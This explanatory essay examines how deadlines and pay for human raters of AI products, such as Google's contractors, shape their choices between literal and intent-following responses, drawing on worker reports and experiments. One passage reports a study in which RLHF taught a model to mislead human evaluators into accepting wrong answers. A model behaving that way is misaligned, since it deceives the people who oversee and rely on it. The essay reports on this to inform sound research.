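Changing a task's time limit or pay could change a rater's choices even if the guidance and the rater's own standards stay the same. Workers who rate Google's AI products have complained about both time limits and pay. No published experiment appears to have tested how either affects the choice between a response that follows the literal wording and one that follows the intent. The evidence comes from workers' accounts, laboratory studies of rules and language, and pay experiments on simpler tasks.

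### Reported deadlines and wages

Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported on people who checked answers from Google's Bard chatbot. They worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture and earned as little as $14 an hour. Documents they shared with Bloomberg showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Six workers said their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex over the previous year. One rater said an automated system flagged people for taking too long, but Google disputed this.

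Google told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and didn't require them to check facts rigorously when judging helpfulness. Three minutes is plenty for some answers. In reply to a word puzzle, the AI listed 43 words, 42 of which were "WOKE," and a rater could reject that in seconds. Another example in the instructions concerned evidence for the right dose of a blood pressure drug, which would take much longer to check.

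More recent accounts concern GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters for Google's Gemini. Bansal (2025) reported in the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* that a 30-minute limit had fallen to 15 minutes. Later press reports described five-minute timers.

GlobalLogic also pays different rates for similar work. According to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), generalist raters started at $16 an hour, while "super raters," who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more. Workers hired through staffing agencies made about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages.

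Most of this evidence is workers' testimony, though the three-minute deadline comes from documents. Some of the workers were campaigning for a union and had reason to stress bad conditions, while Google and its suppliers had reason to play them down. CWA, an American union for communications and technology workers, argues that treating data workers as skilled workers would make AI systems safer and better. That may be true, but none of these accounts measures rating quality.

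At about 240 words a minute, a normal reading speed, reading two 500-word responses once takes just over four minutes. A rater with three minutes would have to skip part of them, even if they spent no time on the request or the decision. The three-minute tasks may have involved shorter texts, but even careful raters could not do a long comparison properly in that time.

### Quick judgments about rules

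People who have to answer quickly seem to judge rules less by their wording. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, tested this with 359 Prolific workers, who judged short cases about rules such as a ban on shoes in an apartment. Three statements, shown for five seconds each, gave the background, the rule with its purpose, and what someone did.

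One group then had four seconds to say whether the person broke the rule. The other group had to wait at least 15 seconds before submitting an answer. They could reread the case during that time, and they had to write a brief explanation of their answer.

| What the person did | Said the rule was broken, within 4 seconds | Said the rule was broken, after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the wording and defeated the purpose | 94% | 96% |
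| Broke only the wording | 52% | 67% |
| Defeated only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
| Neither | 7% | 6% |

The time limit made almost no difference when the wording and the purpose supported the same verdict. When they conflicted, people with more time gave the literal verdict more often, by about 15 percentage points in one kind of case and 17 in the other.

Nunes and colleagues reanalyzed the data to estimate how much each factor raised the chance of a "yes." Breaking the wording raised it by 47.6 percentage points when people had to hurry and 65.7 points when they had to wait. Defeating the purpose raised it by 38.6 points when they had to hurry and 24.2 points when they had to wait. The change for wording is better supported, because Flanagan and colleagues' own analysis, which measured the effects as odds, found a clear change in the weight of wording but no statistically significant change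 for purpose.

Under the earlier assumptions about the two shortened emails, the experiment's percentages imply that a rater would pick the literal response, the dense paragraph, about 55 percent of the time when hurried and about 70 percent when made to wait. If raters behaved like these participants, a shorter deadline would make them follow intent-first guidance more often.

It is doubtful that they would, because the two groups differed in more than time. The hurried group had to remember the rule's wording, while the other group could reread it. Writing an explanation may also have encouraged literal verdicts, which are easier to justify. The experiment can't separate these influences from the effect of extra time. If writing explanations did have this effect, a developer that asked raters to justify every choice might get more literal verdicts.

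The quick verdicts may also have come from moral reactions, which most rating tasks don't provoke. In another of the paper's experiments, 127 law students in Ireland judged rules with either decent or immoral purposes. When someone defeated a decent purpose, the students' agreement that the person had broken the rule rose by 2.02 points on a seven-point scale. When the purpose was immoral, such as a family's wish to protect its "racial purity" by forbidding contact with outsiders, the increase was 0.35 points, which could have been due to chance.

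Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people depart from a rule's wording partly because of what they think is right, not only because they try to work out what the rule's author intended. Intent-first guidance asks raters to judge responses by what the user meant, whether or not the raters care about it. A badly shortened email is unlikely to provoke much moral feeling, so haste might do little to make a rater depart from the user's literal instruction.

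### Quick judgments about implied meaning

Experiments on implied meaning suggest that people interpret sentences more literally when rushed. In *Some Utterances Are Underinformative*, Bott and Noveck (2004) had people judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals." This is literally true, because all elephants are mammals and "some" doesn't rule out "all." Many people call it false, because it implies that some elephants aren't mammals. Participants called such sentences true 72 percent of the time when they had 0.9 seconds to respond, but 56 percent when they had three seconds.

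Distraction seems to have a similar effect. In *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load* (De Neys and Schaeken, 2007), participants had to remember a dot pattern while judging sentences of this kind. They gave more literal answers when the pattern was harder to remember.

The result doesn't extend to every implied meaning. Van Tiel, Pankratz and Sun (2019), in *Scales and Scalarity*, found that people needed extra time to draw the inference from some words but not from others, such as "scarce." Raters in a hurry should also be able to understand some everyday requests, and see, for example, that "Yes" is a poor answer to "Do you know any good lentil recipes?"

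These experiments are also very different from rating work. The sentence "Some elephants are mammals" has no practical purpose and is odd enough that people may wonder what the researchers want. The results show that an inference can take time, but not how many raters would miss one in a real request.

### Obvious and hidden purposes

The rule experiments and the language experiments could both be right if the effect of haste depends on how hard the purpose is to find. A hurried person can react immediately to a purpose that is stated or obvious, but may fall back on the wording if they run out of time to infer one that isn't.

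Flanagan and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the same rule a purpose that was either easy or hard to guess. For example, a ban on shoes was meant either to keep the floor clean or to reduce noise. Before the main experiment, 78 other people rated how likely each purpose was. Their ratings averaged 77.5 percent for the easy purposes and 33.6 percent for the hard ones.

With no time limit, 404 participants leaned toward the wording when the purpose was hard to guess and slightly toward the purpose when it was easy to guess. It made no difference whether the person in the story knew the purpose. Participants seemed to care about what that person could reasonably have worked out.

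The researchers then repeated the comparison with 1,204 people who had to answer either quickly or after a delay. The table shows how much more strongly participants saw a violation when someone broke only the wording than when someone defeated only the purpose. These differences were calculated from the published averages and are in points on a four-point scale. Higher numbers mean more literal judgments, and negative numbers mean participants gave more weight to the purpose.

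| Purpose of the rule | Quick answer | Delayed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to guess | −0.19 | 0.37 |
| Hard to guess | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Haste made people less literal in both rows. The change was about twice as large when the purpose was easy to guess, as the explanation predicts, although the difference between the two changes was barely statistically significant. But the explanation also predicts that haste makes people more literal when the purpose is hard to guess, and it didn't.

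That isn't a fair test of the second prediction, because the researchers told participants the purpose in every case, even when it would have been hard to guess from the rule alone. Neither set of experiments shows what hurried people do when a practical purpose is missing from the request and they have to work it out themselves.

The earlier examples fall on different sides of this gap. The user who wants an email cut to one paragraph says that a manager has to take it in at a glance, so a hurried rater may still judge the responses by that purpose. The user who wants a cover letter's spelling fixed never mentions the second company name. A rater has to find the name, recognize it as a probable mistake, and see why it matters to a job applicant, and each step is less likely when the rater has less time.

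### From four seconds to several minutes

In the rule experiments, participants read the whole case before the four seconds began, so the limit applied only to their decision. A rater's timer also covers reading the request and both responses, looking things up and filling in the form. Five minutes may therefore be too short for a rater to understand what they are judging, even if it is plenty of time for the decision itself.

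This could easily outweigh any tendency of raters to favor intent when they judge quickly. Suppose raters notice the wrong company name in 80 percent of cover letters, and those who notice it choose the response with the warning 75 percent of the time. Those who miss it choose that response only 10 percent of the time, because the warning looks like clutter to them. Overall, raters choose it 62 percent of the time.

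Now suppose a shorter limit means that raters notice the name in only 40 percent of letters. Even if haste makes those who notice it 15 points more likely to choose the response with the warning, the overall rate falls to 42 percent. The raters would look more literal, even though they now thought purpose should matter more.

Reading only part of a text can produce a literal error. In *Calpric*, Qiu, Lie and Austin (2023) hired Mechanical Turk workers to label privacy policies by what companies did with people's data. Some workers had to find the relevant sentences in a full policy. A few read "We do not track your location unless we have your opt-in consent" as a denial of tracking because they stopped at the word "location." Workers also tended to search for keywords instead of reading the whole document.

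The researchers compared this method with showing workers short extracts. With the extracts, accuracy rose from 55 to 78 percent, and the time per label fell from 4.5 minutes to about one minute. They adjusted payments to keep hourly pay roughly the same. The test covered only three policies, but it suggests that reducing the reading can help more than extending a deadline.

A developer would need to be careful applying this to AI responses, because an extract can omit the clue to what the user meant. An extract of the cover letter with only the misspelled sentences would omit the second company name. Splitting a long conversation into short tasks carries the same risk if the user explained their purpose near the beginning.

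Several minutes may not be enough to check an AI response, even when the question has a definite answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training the model on human feedback made its answers more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

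People worked under a time limit both before and after the model's training, so the study doesn't show how much of the problem came from the limit. It also tested correctness rather than intent, but the same problem could occur on a conflict item. A polished response that closely follows the instruction's wording may look complete, and a rater with little time has no obvious reason to keep looking for what it missed.

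Raters may also save time by using a chatbot, which would change the effect of the deadline. Nunes and colleagues gave Flanagan's cases to language models with reminders that they had only four seconds or must reflect for 15. The reminders had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. When told to hurry, Claude 3 Opus classified 89 percent of the cases that violated only a rule's wording as violations, compared with 98 percent when told to reflect. Hurried people did so 52 percent of the time. A rater who copied that model's answers would have judged such cases much more literally than one who rushed.

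Nunes and colleagues varied how much models reasoned before answering. Most models showed no detectable change, but Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss gave more weight to purpose at higher reasoning settings. People became more literal when they had more time, so developers can't assume that extra thinking affects people and models in the same way.

### How pay affects the quality of simpler work

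Very low pay seems to produce poor work, but raising an already adequate wage may do little to improve it. To decide how much to offer, Qiu and colleagues tested several pay rates on text that others had already labeled. Agreement between workers was 31.9 percent when they earned less than $1 an hour, 76.0 percent at $5.20 and 77.0 percent at $13. Paying more than $5.20 didn't improve accuracy either.

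This was a calibration step for a larger project, and the researchers give no sample size for it. Different wages may also have attracted different workers. The researchers don't say how they calculated the percentages, and elsewhere in the project they accepted a label only if at least four of five workers chose it, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's agreement figures. The steep rise from the lowest pay rate is probably real, but the data can't show exactly where better pay stops helping.

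The Mechanical Turk study mentioned earlier paid workers one cent per comparison. At that rate, a worker has to finish a comparison every 36 seconds to make $1 an hour, and about every seven seconds to make $5.20 an hour. Seven seconds is too short to read much more than the first line of each response.

In experiments reported in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to sort images or solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded than the others. However, workers paid by quota did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate.

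Bonuses for good work can help on some tasks. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses improved proofreading when they were large enough for workers to notice, but had no such effect on other tasks. The researchers concluded that a bonus works only when people can do better by trying harder. They also found signs that ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk already works a little like a bonus, because workers think a client may refuse to pay for bad work.

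Some parts of judging intent depend on careful reading, so a bonus for accuracy might help. A rater who reads a cover letter more carefully is more likely to spot the second company name. Effort helps less when the rater then has to decide whether a warning about the name is helpful or intrusive. A rater who misunderstands how the developer wants them to weigh those possibilities may try harder and still choose the literal response. In Laux and colleagues' experiment with building entrances, the bonus raised accuracy by less than two points and had a clear effect only for people who knew the full rules.

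Researchers sometimes attribute poor work by online workers to weak incentives. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, expected crowd workers to agree with trained coders less than language models would, because crowd workers have less reason to pay attention. The crowd workers did agree less, but the trained coders were the paper's authors, three doctoral students in political science, so differences in knowledge could also explain the result.

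GlobalLogic's two pay tiers raise the same problem. If super raters judged intent better than generalists, the reason might be their education rather than their higher wage. Comparing direct employees with similarly qualified agency workers would be more informative, though the agencies may recruit different kinds of people. No such comparison appears to have been published.

Paying for more ratings won't necessarily settle disagreements either. Qiu and colleagues took 100 texts on which workers hadn't agreed enough and sent them to new workers up to two more times. Only three then reached the required level of agreement, and the researchers suspected that many of the others were ambiguous. Extra ratings of "Can you check this?" would be similarly unlikely to show whether the user wanted a grammar check or a fact check.

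### What different payments reward on a conflict item

An hourly wage gives raters time to work out what the user meant, but it pays them the same if they judge by the literal wording. A piece rate pays for each finished comparison, so time spent looking for a hidden problem costs the rater money. An accuracy bonus pays raters for matching the developer's answer, which helps only if that answer reflects what the user meant.

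These payments can have surprising effects when careful rating takes longer. Suppose a careful rater spends five minutes on a comparison and a skimming rater spends two. The careful rater picks the accepted response on 90 percent of ordinary items and 70 percent of conflict items, while the skimming rater does so on 85 percent and 30 percent. If one comparison in ten is a conflict item, the careful rater's overall accuracy is 88 percent and the skimming rater's is 79.5 percent.

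| Payment | Careful rater's hourly earnings | Skimming rater's hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $16 an hour | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| $1 per comparison | $12.00 | $30.00 |
| $1 per comparison, plus 50 cents for each accepted answer | $17.28 | $41.93 |
| $16 an hour, plus $4 an hour for getting at least six of ten conflict items right | $19.40 | $16.19 |

The skimming rater finishes 30 comparisons an hour and gets about 24 right, while the careful rater finishes 12 and gets about 11 right. Under the piece rate, the skimming rater therefore earns two and a half times as much. Adding a bonus for each accepted answer, however large, still leaves the skimming rater earning more. Paying only for correct answers on conflict items also fails, because the skimming rater reaches more of those items.

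The last scheme works better because the bonus depends on the share of conflict items a rater gets right, so finishing more comparisons doesn't help. The careful rater has about an 85 percent chance of earning the bonus, and the skimming rater has about a 5 percent chance. The scheme requires a good answer key and test items that raters can't tell from the rest of their work.

A strict timer also removes much of the advantage of an hourly wage. If the limit is three minutes, the careful rater in this example can't finish a comparison. A rater who fears losing the job for being slow has much the same reason to hurry as one paid per task. According to Alba, Appen's workers had received several emails offering bonuses for working longer hours, which reward the amount of work rather than its quality.

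Accuracy targets can put pressure on raters too. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97 percent accurate while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. Content moderation may have clearer answers than response comparisons. On comparisons like those in OpenAI's summarization project, even a perfect rater would agree with a single researcher only about 84 percent of the time. A 97 percent target there would give raters a strong incentive to learn the checker's habits, and limiting their questions to each other would make it harder to learn the reasons behind the answers.

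Letting raters admit a lapse without losing pay may be more useful. Qiu and colleagues asked workers whether they had paid close attention and done their best, and paid them in full whatever they answered. The researchers discarded the labels of those who said no and had other people redo the work. Of the discarded labels, 63 percent were wrong. A developer could similarly let raters say they ran out of time, pay them anyway, and give the comparison to someone else with a longer limit.

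To measure the effect of time limits, a developer could randomly give raters five or fifteen minutes for the same conflict items, at the same hourly wage. With about 350 independent ratings in each group, it would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent in choices that match the user's intent. It could test pay separately by fixing the time limit and randomly assigning raters an hourly wage or a piece rate. After each choice, raters could write down why they thought the user wanted the response. Their answers would help show whether those who picked the literal response missed the user's purpose or recognized it but followed the wording anyway.
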